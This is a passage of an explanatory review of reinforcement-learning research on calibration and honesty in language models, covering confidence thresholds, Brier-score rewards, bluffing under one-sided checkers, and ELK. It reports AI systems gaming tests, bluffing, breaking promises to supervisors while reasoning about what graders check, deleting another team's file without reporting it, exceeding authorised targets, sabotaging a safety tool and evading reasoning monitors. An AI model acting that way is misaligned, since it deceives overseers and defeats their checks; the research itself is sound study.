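A fixed penalty for wrong answers suits only one tolerance for error, but a trivia player may want a best guess, while a doctor may want no answer when the model is less than 95% confident. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question, along with a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. An earlier attempt to train a single model this way failed because the model made about the same number of errors whatever threshold it was given.

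He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, found that standard GRPO usually erases the size of the penalty for wrong answers, because it divides the rewards in each group by their spread. In a group with four wrong answers and four abstentions, for example, the wrong answers score −1 and the abstentions +1 after the division, whether the penalty was 1 or 9. The researchers removed the division and scaled the rewards so that very large penalties would not dominate training.

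Their 4-billion-parameter model did respond to the threshold. As the requested accuracy rose from 10% to 90%, it went from abstaining on about 19% of questions to 49%, and its accuracy on the rest rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% requested. When it had to answer every question, it was right 57.4% of the time, compared with 58.2% for a model trained on a right-or-wrong reward, so it lost little knowledge by learning to abstain.

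The method did much less for the obscure facts tested in SimpleQA-Verified. A larger model, with 30 billion parameters, fell short of the requested accuracy by 37 points on average, the same as after right-or-wrong training. Its score under the penalties improved, so it must have answered fewer questions, but its answers were hardly more reliable. A penalty can teach a model to act on its uncertainty only if the model can distinguish its uncertain answers from the rest.

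### Paying for accurate confidence

A model can also answer every question and state how likely it is to be right. A scoring rule is called proper if stating the accurate probability gives the best expected score. The Brier score is a proper rule whose penalty is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 for right and 0 for wrong.

Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. Stating 70% costs 0.09 if it is right and 0.49 if it is wrong, or 0.21 on average. Stating 100% costs 0.30 on average, and stating 50% costs 0.25. In general, if the chance of being right is q and the stated confidence is c, the average cost is

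q(1 − q) + (c − q)²

The second term is zero when the stated confidence is accurate. The first term is zero when the answer is certain to be right or certain to be wrong. A model trained on the Brier score alone can therefore give an absurd answer, state 0% confidence and get a perfect score.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, close this loophole by adding 1 point for a right answer. A model that states its confidence accurately then earns

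q − q(1 − q) = q²

on average, so an answer with a better chance of being right always earns more. This reward is closely related to the confidence thresholds. He and colleagues show that it equals twice the average score, over all thresholds from 0 to 1, of a model that answers whenever its stated confidence reaches the threshold.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, tested the loophole. When they trained a model with 3 billion parameters on the Brier score alone, its accuracy fell to almost zero on all four datasets. They also tried a reward that kept the point for a right answer but doubled the weight of the Brier score, so that a deliberately wrong answer earns more than a sincere attempt whenever q is below 50%. On questions about incomplete sets of documents, this reward gave an accuracy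 of 53% on the easy questions and 10% on the hard ones, compared with 63% and 21% under right-or-wrong training. Accuracy collapsed on one mathematics dataset but hardly changed on another, so training does not always exploit a bad incentive. With the original weight, accuracy stayed close to that of right-or-wrong training.

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of these paragraphs. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy.

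| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on six other datasets | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| With the Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Training with a right-or-wrong reward made calibration worse on datasets the model had not trained on. Adding the Brier score to the reward improved calibration on every dataset and lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by less than a point. In a similar experiment on mathematics, adding it lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 72.7% and calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10. Asking the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward to analyse its own uncertainty helped only slightly, so most of the improvement came from the change in reward.

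An error of 0.21 on unfamiliar datasets is still large, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other. The stated confidence levels are also coarse. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* reports that even after calibration training, they cluster around a few values, which are the same for right and wrong answers. A model that He and colleagues trained with Damani and colleagues' method gave only multiples of 10%.

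### When a program can check only one of two answers

The rewards so far assume that a program can recognise every right answer, but often it can recognise only one kind. For example, a test can show that software has a bug, but no number of passed tests can show that it has none.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, study what this does to a model that judges whether Python functions are correct. The model can answer "buggy" and give an input on which the function fails. A checker runs the function on that input and pays r if it does fail and nothing otherwise. The model can also answer "correct", which earns a fixed amount b without any check. On a buggy function, "correct" is a safe bluff. (The researchers had tests that would have exposed the bluffs, but deliberately left them out of the reward, so that every buggy function stood for one whose bug the tests miss.)

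Let p be the share of the model's bug reports that the checker accepts. On a buggy function, an honest attempt earns pr on average and a bluff earns b. If k of the n answers in a GRPO group are bluffs, the average reward of the group is (kb + (n − k)pr)/n. A bluff beats that average by

(n − k)/n × (b − pr)

which is positive when b is larger than pr. Training therefore favours honest attempts when

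pr / b > 1

For the first code model tested, p was 0.735 and b was 0.3, so r had to be above about 0.41. With r at 0.388, about 95% of that threshold, the model stopped reporting bugs within 20 training steps.

Setting b to zero would not solve the problem, because only the answer "buggy" could then earn a reward, and the model would probably learn to give it for every function.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested the condition on logic, code and school mathematics. In the logic task, the model decides whether a goal follows from given facts and rules. "Yes" earns b even without a valid proof, so it corresponds to "correct". "No" earns r only if the model gives a valid list of everything that does follow. In mathematics, the safe answer is "I don't know", so the model may give up on problems it could solve.

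A run counted as collapsed if the model ended up giving the answer in question ("buggy", "no" or an attempted solution) in at most 20% of the relevant cases, and as surviving if it did so in at least 60%.

| Task | p before training | Nearest ratio where every run collapsed | Nearest ratio where every run survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, two-level proofs | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Logic, three-level proofs | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
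| Code, Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Code, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| School mathematics | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

No run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse. Most of these figures come from one or two runs, and the models had only 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. The runs also left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, and including it would move the threshold.

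### Honesty as a race

Some runs survived just below 1 because p rose during training. To isolate this effect, Bottman and Oblomkov ran a control they call the lottery, which rewarded honest attempts at random, with probability equal to the starting model's success rate. At first it gave the same average reward as the checker, but it gave the model no incentive to improve.

On the easier logic task at a ratio of 0.95, honesty fell to between 6% and 48% in the four runs with the real checker, then recovered to between 68% and 85%. The success rate had meanwhile risen from 0.77 to about 0.87, which lifted the ratio above 1. All four lottery runs collapsed. Bottman and Oblomkov describe this as a race between bluffs crowding out honest attempts and the remaining honest attempts getting better. Honesty survives if pr overtakes b before the honest attempts disappear. At a ratio of 0.80, this did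 not happen in any run.

The mathematics runs used the wrong-answer penalty L described earlier. Adding L to every payoff gives L for abstaining, 1 + L for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the condition pr/b > 1 becomes p > L/(1 + L). With p at 0.701, the break-even penalty is 2.34. At 1.25 times that penalty, the model still answered 94% of new problems, because its accuracy had risen above the new break-even point of 75%.

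At four times the break-even penalty, the model replied "I don't know" to at least 99% of problems, including those it had solved in all eight attempts before training. According to the formula for a single question, it should have kept answering those. But training does not adjust each question separately, so a penalty meant to stop guesses on hard questions can also stop the model from answering easy ones.

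### The early dip and the cost of overpaying

Half of the functions in the code task had no bug, and for those "correct" is the right answer. Training on them makes "correct" more likely, and the change spills over to buggy functions because the model chooses between the same two verdicts. Honesty therefore rises at a given step only if

p̃r / b > 1 + κ

where p̃ is the success rate on buggy functions, with more weight on those where the model still wavers. The extra term is the pull from functions without a bug:

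κ = s × (W_o × c) / (W_t × b)

W_t measures how undecided the model is about functions with a bug, and W_o measures the same for functions without one. A function adds 1/4 if the model is equally likely to give either verdict, and nothing if it always gives the same one. The variable c is the reward advantage of the right verdict on functions without a bug, and it equals b in the code task. The factor s compares how much the verdict on a buggy function shifts after an update on functions without a bug with how much it shifts after an update on another buggy function.

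At the start of code training κ was close to 1, so an honest attempt had to earn about twice as much reward as a bluff for honesty to rise immediately. κ shrank as the model's answers about the functions without a bug became more consistent, so honesty could fall at first and recover later. When an honest attempt earned 1.25 times as much as a bluff, the share of buggy functions that the Qwen model called buggy fell from 66% to 0% by step 30, then rose to 39% by step 100. A developer who stopped at step 30 would have concluded that the reward only increased bluffing.

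In one run, the researchers trained the same model only on buggy functions, which makes κ zero. The dip disappeared, and the model caught 92% of bugs by step 10. But by step 30 it called every function buggy, including those without a bug.

Setting the reward for honest bug reports too high has a similar effect. At a reward ratio of 2, the two code models still called 79% and 78% of the bug-free functions correct, about as many as before training. At a ratio of 3, they caught more bugs but called only 45% and 52% of the bug-free functions correct. The turning point predicted from the spillover measured before training was near 2.2. A developer who tracked only the drop in bluffs would have preferred the higher ratio, even though it led the models to reject about half of the bug-free functions. Excessive rewards did little harm in the logic task, where a proved "yes" received a higher reward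 than a bluff.

### Starting generously, then cutting the payoff

After a model has improved under a high payoff, it can stay honest at a lower payoff that would have made it bluff at the start. Bottman and Oblomkov therefore suggest training with a ratio above 1, measuring the success rate again, and lowering the payoff once the new rate is high enough to keep the ratio above 1.

On the easier logic task, the model trained for 100 steps at a ratio of 3, which was then cut to 0.95. Both ratios use the original success rate, and with the improved rate of 0.866, the ratio after the cut was actually 1.06. The model stayed 89% to 99% honest for another 100 steps, without the deep dip seen in runs that started at 0.95.

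On the harder logic task, the generous phase rewarded only valid proofs and valid lists, which is possible because a program can check both. This raised the success rate from 0.66 to 0.77. After the reward was cut, honesty never fell below 67% in three runs and ended between 78% and 82%. In runs that used the lower reward from the start, it ended between 20% and 47%. The schedule should be most useful where a permanently high reward does harm, as it did in code, but Bottman and Oblomkov tested the schedule only on logic.

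### What the collapsed models still represent

Bottman and Oblomkov tested whether a model that answers "yes" to everything can still recognise when the answer is "no". They fitted a linear probe to the starting model's activations on the easier logic task and left the probe unchanged while the model trained. In the ten models that collapsed, the probe still scored a random case where "yes" was true higher than a random case where it was false 92% to 99% of the time. The researchers call the behaviour bluffing because the models still represented this difference but their answers no longer reflected it.

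However, training had shifted the scores of the false cases upwards. A developer who fitted a probe before training and kept its threshold would have missed 55% to 98% of the bluffs, depending on the collapsed model, even though the information needed to catch most of them was still there.

### Passing the tests without doing the task

In the code experiments, the checker never rewarded a false bug report. The tests that grade ordinary programming work are easier to fool. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes the usual setup, in which a coding agent gets a copy of a codebase and a description of a problem, and earns the reward if its changes pass hidden tests. An agent might pass without solving the problem, for instance by handling only the cases the tests cover.

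*Coding or Cheating?* examines how leading models behaved on hard tasks of this kind. The models differed in whether, how often and how extensively they exploited the reward. Some identified the setting as a benchmark and exploited it anyway.

How often agents cheat also depends on the opportunities a task offers, as *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) shows. No agent cheated on problems from the 2025 AIME mathematics contest, but an automatic check flagged most runs on another benchmark, BFCL. Where cheating was possible, GLM-5.2 averaged 1.6 instances per run and Kimi K3 averaged 0.8, almost always by looking up which test items had failed and writing training examples to cover them. Two GPT models averaged 0.3 and 0.1, mostly by repeating the same procedure with different random seeds and keeping the best score. With either method, the score can be computed correctly and still overstate what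 the agent achieved.

Counting cheating fairly requires a way to recognise it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants loopholes in 89 realistic coding environments so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gives agents a machine-learning task along with the answers to a public test set, and forbids them to use those answers except through the official scoring program. Both study models after training, so they can't show how much of any cheating comes from training on verifiable rewards.

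*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports experiments with 20,111 agents from six leading models, using programming problems with a faulty test. The instructions forbid bypassing tests and tell an agent to write "ABORT" and explain why if it can't complete the task as specified. An honest agent either solves the problem and fails the faulty test, or aborts. An agent can pass only by cheating, for example by returning the wrong value that the test requires.

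If a developer used these tests as a training reward, only agents that cheat would earn it. Rewarding "ABORT" as well would make honesty more attractive, but a grading program that can't identify the faulty tests would have to reward every abort. An agent with a 40% chance of solving a difficult but valid task would then get a higher expected reward by giving up whenever the reward for aborting was more than 40% of the full reward.

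## Does a better grader make a model honest, or only attentive to the grader?

A model may stop cheating after a developer repairs the faulty tests, penalises bluffs and retrains it. It may have become honest, or it may only have learned what the new grader catches. These two outcomes look the same until the model works under a weaker grader or no grader.

A model that attends only to the grader is called reward-seeking. It chooses the actions it believes its grader will reward, whatever the developer intended. This differs from reward hacking, because a model can learn a single trick, such as skipping difficult tests, without representing a grader at all, and a reward-seeker behaves well as long as it believes good behaviour earns the reward.

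### Why both score alike in training

If an honest model and a reward-seeker give the same answers, they get the same scores, so training favours neither.

Ajeya Cotra argued in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022) that a reward-seeking model may even earn more reward than an honest one. A capable model that understands its own training can work out what the graders want to see and supply it, which she calls playing the training game. When the graders hold a false belief, this model can confirm it, while an honest model corrects them and loses reward. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) distinguishes models that want the reward itself from models that seek it for some later purpose, such as stopping developers from modifying them, though either kind can appear honest during training.

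Under the rewards used earlier (1 for honesty, 2 for a missed lie, −1 for a caught one), a model that knew exactly which lies its grader misses would tell only those and otherwise answer honestly. If it could lie safely on 10% of questions, its average reward would be 1.1, compared with 1 for an honest model. If the grader improved until only 1% of questions allowed a safe lie, the average would fall to 1.01, and with a perfect grader it would be 1. Better grading therefore shrinks the advantage of reward-seeking but can't make it negative, because a reward-seeker can always give the honest answer.

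A model that lies only when it predicts the grader will miss the lie can still get less reward than it would by being honest. By the earlier break-even rule, this happens if the grader catches more than a third of those lies. This is a reason to make graders hard to predict as well as accurate.

An honest model and a reward-seeker can score equally well without being equally likely to emerge from training. The honest model has to report what it believes, while the reward-seeker also has to estimate what each grader checks. If graders reward honesty consistently, honesty may be simpler to learn, and training may settle on it first. Carlsmith counts the extra reasoning that scheming requires as a possible disadvantage for schemers, though perhaps a small one.

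How much better grading helps depends on how consistently it rewards honesty. If graders reward flattery on one task and a hard-coded test result on another, a model that learns honesty must also learn exceptions, while "do what the grader rewards" covers every case with one rule. Better grading could therefore promote honesty indirectly by removing the exceptions. Whether it does so in practice is hard to test, because an honest model and one that follows the grader can get the same scores on ordinary tests.

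### Giving copies of a model opposite beliefs

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to distinguish honesty from attention to the grader. Researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, changed what a model believed about its grader and measured how much its behaviour changed.

The researchers trained each copy of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts, written as though a certain claim about the grader were true. The documents described what people and graders preferred, but never showed an AI acting on those preferences. The researchers didn't just state the grader's preferences in the prompt because a capable model may disbelieve such a statement or recognise it as a test. GPT-5.5, for example, treated one such prompt as a test and sided with the user.

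Changing the belief about the grader alone gave misleading results, because models drew further conclusions from it. If a grader rewards a certain style of code, a helpful model may infer that users like that style too. So the researchers always set the grader against someone else. In one copy's documents, the grader wanted behaviour f and OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. In the other copy's, they swapped places. The measure of reward-seeking is

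rate of f when the grader wants f − rate of f when the grader wants the opposite

A model that ignores both parties scores zero, one that follows the grader scores above zero, and one that follows the leadership scores below it. (For most comparisons, the researchers used log-odds instead of plain rates, so that behaviours which start out very common or very rare can still register a change.)

To check the method, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, one to please the leadership and one to please users. The measure mostly identified whom each model was trained to please, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to weak training, since the original model had already leaned towards the grader.

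They then applied the method to checkpoints of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which are copies saved partway through training. These came from a reinforcement learning run aimed at capabilities, without safety training, so they are not the o3 that OpenAI released. In the main honesty test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will never use a certain file-editing tool, but its coding task then turns out to be impossible to finish without that tool. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke the promise.

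| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke the promise about 87% of the time even before it saw any documents, so the documents did not teach it to lie. Believing that the grader rewards honesty cut the rate to 9%. Under that belief the late checkpoint was more honest than the early one, so a developer who tested only that condition would have concluded that further training had improved the model.

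In one transcript, which the researchers picked as a clear example, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader runs unit tests, which would fail if the model admitted defeat, so it should make the promise and break it. In a second test, where the model could falsify figures in a report, the gap was also small early in training and large late in training.

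The same trend appeared in morally neutral choices, such as using single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the checkpoints increasingly followed the grader over users, the leadership and an invented European law. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader, so the models had not simply become more responsive to everyone's wishes. The rise was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

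This is the best evidence so far that reinforcement learning can produce attention to the grader instead of honesty, but it comes from a single training run and short tasks. The method also assumes that the invented documents change only the intended belief. Safety training might have changed the result, but would not necessarily have removed the habit. The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI* reports that Apollo Research tested o3 itself in 2025 and saw it accept a ban on a tool, use the tool anyway, and invent another explanation when a simulated administrator asked.

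### Rewarding the refund or judging the conversation

A reward can also depend on what the model does for someone, which leaves the model less room to earn it with a persuasive account. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) compares such a reward with a judge's verdict. In its simulated customer service, a customer is owed something, such as a refund to a bank card. The agent's private instructions describe heavy pressure to avoid providing it but never mention lying. Before each conversation, the researchers asked the model a neutral question about what the customer was owed. They scored only the cases it answered correctly, so ignorance can't explain a false denial.

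Of the 18 models tested, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 almost never lied under this incentive, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in more than half of the cases. Without the incentive, the models whose results the researchers list lied at most 2.1% of the time.

The researchers then trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which lied in 51% of new cases before training. The most successful method was to sample several conversations, keep those in which the agent actually delivered what it owed, and train the model to imitate them. A program could check delivery in the simulated company's records, so this required no judge. Deception fell to 40%, a reduction of 11 points (95% interval 3 to 18). Two other training methods with the same reward reduced it by 5 and 2 points, which could be chance.

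In another version, GPT-5.1 read the conversations and labelled the lies. Training on the conversations it labelled honest barely changed how often the model lied under the incentive (47% before, 45% after). But in conversations without the incentive, the share of lies that went unnoticed and cost the customer the refund rose from 41% to 76%. Training on the conversations labelled deceptive raised it to 77%. Because training on either set had about the same effect, the researchers attribute the rise to fine-tuning on these conversations, not to which label was rewarded. The honest set may have contained lies that GPT-5.1 missed, but the researchers did not test this. The estimates have margins of error of roughly 25 points either way.

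Basing the reward on the refund worked better than basing it on a reading of the conversation, but the model still lied in two cases out of five. The new cases came from the same eight kinds of service as the training cases, and the experiment can't show whether the model had become more honest or had learned that refunds earn reward.

The researchers varied how much the simulated customer trusted the agent. Among the 11 models that lied most, lies succeeded about 18% of the time with suspicious customers and 58% with trusting ones, yet the models lied in about 38% of cases with each group. This counts against the idea that models lie only when they expect to get away with it. However, the customer wasn't their grader, and the models could judge the customer's suspicion only from the messages.

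### How rewarded cheating spreads

A grader's mistakes can also affect tasks that it never graded. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic showed this in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025). They gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it in coding environments that Anthropic had used for real models. The model learned to cheat, and around the time it cheated successfully in more than 2% of its attempts, its scores began to worsen on all six tests for other kinds of misbehaviour.

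The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes a model that pretended to follow safety rules while reasoning privately about harmful goals, though nobody had trained it to deceive people. When asked to help with code for the safety study itself, it wrote a weakened tool for detecting misalignment.

Ordinary RLHF only partly fixed this. The model behaved well in chat, which resembled the conversations in its safety training, but kept misbehaving in programming tasks. A model that had learned where its behavior is graded would act this way, but so would one that had simply learned separate habits for separate settings. More varied safety training worked better, as did preventing the cheating in the first place.

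The researchers also found a remedy that doesn't involve the grader, which they call inoculation prompting. They changed the training instructions to present cheating as acceptable. The model still learned to cheat, but it showed much less of the other misbehaviour. Strict warnings against cheating made the misbehaviour worse. The proposed explanation is that a model rewarded for breaking a rule learns to be the kind of model that breaks rules, and that permission prevents this because cheating no longer breaks a rule.

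If this is right, correcting a grader's errors also prevents deception that the grader would never have seen. Inoculation is less dependable because the developer has to foresee the cheating. Højmark and colleagues also cite later work in which inoculation left bad behaviour that appeared only in particular contexts.

Højmark and colleagues found that rewarding a model for cheating can also make it more attentive to graders in general. Redwood Research, a safety organisation, supplied two models that had learned to edit the tests meant to check their code. On a matter of coding style unrelated to this cheating, the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. The cheating version of Kimi K2.5 shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for the original.

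### Do the newest models cheat less?

In December 2026, news reports said that the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models cheat far less than others. The figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan. It compares developers with one another and does not follow their models over time. Gray Swan (2026) says it pays for these tests itself.

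The cheating test covers 25 ordinary agent tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one in which an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

CheatBench, a test from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, gives much higher rates. Each task includes a planted file with the finished answer, and the agent decides whether to use it. The table combines figures from Gray Swan and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* with CheatBench results. Those results come from IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, except for Astra's, which come from 24tv.ua's *Випробування показали найбільш оманливий ШІ*.

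| Model | Cheating, Gray Swan | Cheating, CheatBench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 11% |
| OpenAI's Astra | 0.8% (GPT-6.2) | 48.2% (September) |
| Google's Gemini | 8.0% (4 Neon), 62.8% (3.8 Flash) | 75% |
| Grok | 50.9% (4.7) | 78% |

Part of the difference comes from how cheating is defined. 24tv.ua reports that CheatBench did not expressly forbid using the planted file, so an agent that used it was not always breaking a rule it had been given. But one Claude Opus model, after seven failed attempts to design a protein, wrote that it shouldn't look at or copy another agent's results, and then opened them. Rates also varied widely within a single model. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 5% of games and in all of the complex reports and knowledge tasks, so an average rate depends heavily on which tasks the test includes.

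OpenAI's before-and-after comparison of its own models comes closer to showing a trend. The company based a test on an incident in which its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. When given a difficult or impossible task, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

That is a large improvement in behaviour, but we would expect it under either reading, because a reward-seeker that recognises a test for cheating has good reason not to cheat. According to the newsletter Transformer, GPT-6 Astra mentioned that it might be taking a test far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and Apollo Research concluded that this made Apollo's test results less informative.

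A model's written reasoning might show whether it is honest or only attentive to the grader, but that reasoning has become a less reliable guide. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could evade monitors that read its reasoning, although it was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions overall. Most of the evidence comes from tests that instructed the model to evade the monitors, so it doesn't show whether the model does this unprompted.

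This doesn't look like reward-seeking, since it lowered the model's score. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the tasks, some of which involved teaching models to evade monitors. OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right in many cases. But the gap grew during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI could not identify why. So a model can cheat less for reward and still deceive its developers in another way.

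Deliberately poor work is unusually hard to grade because it looks like an honest failure unless the grader knows what the model could have achieved. A false report, by contrast, contradicts something the grader could check. Reading the model's reasoning helps only when the reasoning reveals the deception. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites a finding that 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale, so a monitor would have had to rely on something else in the other 28%.

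### Which deception a grader can reach

Better grading most directly reduces deception that the grader's own errors reward, such as when a model invents references because a grader approved invented ones earlier. This works on both honest models and reward-seekers, as the late o3 checkpoint showed when it kept its promises because it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

Imitated deception, which a model copies from human text, exists before any grading and doesn't need a reward to persist. To discourage it, the grader has to score it below an honest answer, so the deception has to appear in training and the grader has to catch it. If a model tells a certain kind of lie once in every 1,000 relevant answers, and training includes 500 relevant answers, there is a 61% chance that the lie never appears. If the grader catches 70% of these lies, there is about a 30% chance that training penalises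 at least one and a 14% chance that the grader approves at least one.

For the lies that never appear, a developer has to hope that honesty learned elsewhere carries over. It carried over to new customers in the refund experiment, but MacDiarmid and colleagues found that good behaviour learned in chat did not carry over to programming. An honest model should stay honest in situations that nobody grades, while a reward-seeker has no particular reason to. Developers who improve a grader could therefore repeat the opposite-beliefs test before and after training. If the model lies less but the gap between the two copies has widened, much of the improvement depends on what the model believes about its grader.

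## What happens when no grader can check the answer?

Developers need to know some of the right answers to train a lie detector, penalise bluffs or test whether a debate helped the judge. As models take on harder work, developers can check fewer of the models' answers against a known correct one.

### Costly checks, scarce experts and late answers

Some work can be checked, but not for every answer in training. An accountant could trace every figure in one long report to its source, but could not do so for the millions of answers a training run produces. A developer can still check a random sample. If the check itself is sound, any kind of lie might be caught, whereas a grader with a fixed blind spot always misses the same kind, which the policy can learn to tell. With the payoffs used earlier (1 for honesty, 2 for a missed lie), checking a tenth of the answers deters lying if a caught lie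 earns less than −8. The audit experiment by Wang and colleagues suggested that rare, heavy penalties make training noisy, so it is better to check more answers and punish less.

Other work needs an expert to check it, and experts are scarce. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by one of its models. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty in his own field. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had a computer-checked proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Another mathematician found even the list of summaries, which was about 40 pages long, overwhelming. Critiques, quotations and debates can help experts check more work in the same time, or help judges with less expertise. A probe fitted to experts' labels can direct experts to the suspicious answers.

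The hardest case is work that nobody can check in time. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026), a LessWrong post, gives the example of whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models. Developers can find out once those models exist, but by then they have already relied on advice about the technique. Waiting is possible for some questions. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had models write research proposals from the literature as it stood in 2025, then compared the proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but not the concrete approaches. That comparison required a year's wait, and it measures whether a model predicts what researchers will do, which may differ from what they should do.

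A bigger budget or a better expert doesn't help with questions like frmsaul's. A debate might still expose a bad argument, and a lie detector might flag an answer that the model represents as false. But developers have to build and test both methods on questions with known answers, then hope they work on the rest.

### The diamond and the camera

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, use an imaginary vault to explain why that hope may fail. An AI system operates the machinery that protects a diamond in the vault from thieves, and people watch through a camera. One part of the system, the predictor, uses the video so far to predict what the camera would show next under a possible plan. The system searches through many plans and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people.

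Many of the plans are too complicated to follow, so people judge them by the video alone. A plan that swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, or feeds the camera a false picture, looks as good as one that protects the real diamond. The robot hand described at the beginning fooled its raters in the same way, and lines drawn into the scene exposed it. More cameras would help here too, at least for a while, but a system that searches through enough plans might find a deceptive one that looks good on every camera.

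To predict the video correctly, the predictor must account for the tampering, so its internal state probably represents that the diamond is gone, even though the camera doesn't show it. Christiano and his co-authors call this latent knowledge. They want to train another part of the model, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

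Two very different reporters would do equally well under the obvious training method, which uses cases so simple that people are sure of the answer. A "direct translator" reads the diamond's location from the predictor's representation and puts it into words. A "human simulator" works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer.

| Case | Person's verdict | Direct translator | Human simulator |
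|---|---|---|---|
| Simple plan, diamond safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Clumsy tampering, diamond gone | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| Subtle tampering, diamond gone | Safe | Gone | Safe |

The reporters differ only in the last row, and people can't correctly label cases like that. Mistakes in the training labels can also make training favour the simulator. If people mislabel 2% of the training cases, a perfectly accurate translator agrees with 98% of the labels, while a simulator that also predicts the mistakes can agree with all of them.

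The same ambiguity affects the probes described earlier. In the DolusChat experiments, anyone who read the assistant's instructions could recognise its lies, so a probe could score well by detecting either "this is false" or "an informed person would call this false". The second kind of probe would miss a lie that no person could recognise.

Training would not necessarily produce a human simulator. The predictor already represents the situation, so translating that representation might well be the easiest thing to learn. Christiano and colleagues look for any plausible case in which a method would fail, because they want a method that keeps working however capable models become. Language models make the worry more concrete, since pretraining teaches them to predict what people would write.

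### Can better training data separate the two?

Suppose a person operates the vault, secretly tampers with the camera and then labels the case. Christiano and colleagues imagine a camera with a hundred software flaws that a person could discover. The operator exploits flaw 9, but an observer who thinks only of flaws 12, 17 and 90 finds nothing wrong and says that the diamond is safe. A reporter that imitates the observer gets this case wrong, so training on the operator's label discourages that imitation.

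But a reporter could imitate a more careful person who checks all hundred flaws. It would get all those cases right and still fail on an attack that relies on physics nobody has discovered.

People could learn more from AI assistants before they label anything. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that debate and similar methods give people honest help. They object that training a network may produce knowledge with fewer resources than any assistant would need to explain it. For example, building a model that predicts how proteins fold may take far fewer resources than building one that can also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. The reporter could then imitate the best-informed person the developer has the resources to produce, and it would fail on anything beyond that person's understanding.

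"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers having people adopt whatever description of the world best predicts the videos. That description might contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond or a robber, in which case people couldn't use it to tell whether the diamond is still there.

Each of these improvements would catch tampering that the previous one missed, which is valuable if real systems don't go far beyond human understanding. But none of them guarantees that training will produce a translator. Christiano and colleagues conclude that training must also favour the translator when both reporters fit the data equally well. They tried several ways to do this, such as penalising certain reporters, but found arguments against those too.

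### How well do graders judge research now?

Developers hope to use models for AI safety research, but much of that work can't be checked against known answers. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can at least tell which research proposals experienced people prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals to answer questions about AI safety. Ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, with four scoring each proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

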